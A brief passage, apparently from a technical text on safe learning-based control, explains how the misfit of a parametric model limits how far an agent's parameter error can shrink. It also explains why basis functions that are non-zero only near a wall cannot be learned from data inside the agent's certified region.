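The misfit of a parametric model sets the same kind of floor. In Cohen and Belta's analysis, the error in θ shrinks exponentially, but only to a level that depends on the misfit. An engineer can reduce the misfit by adding functions to Y, but the agent has to learn a coefficient for each one from data inside its certified region. If a function is non-zero only near the wall, the agent cannot learn its coefficient from data on the left, and the distance penalty applies again.
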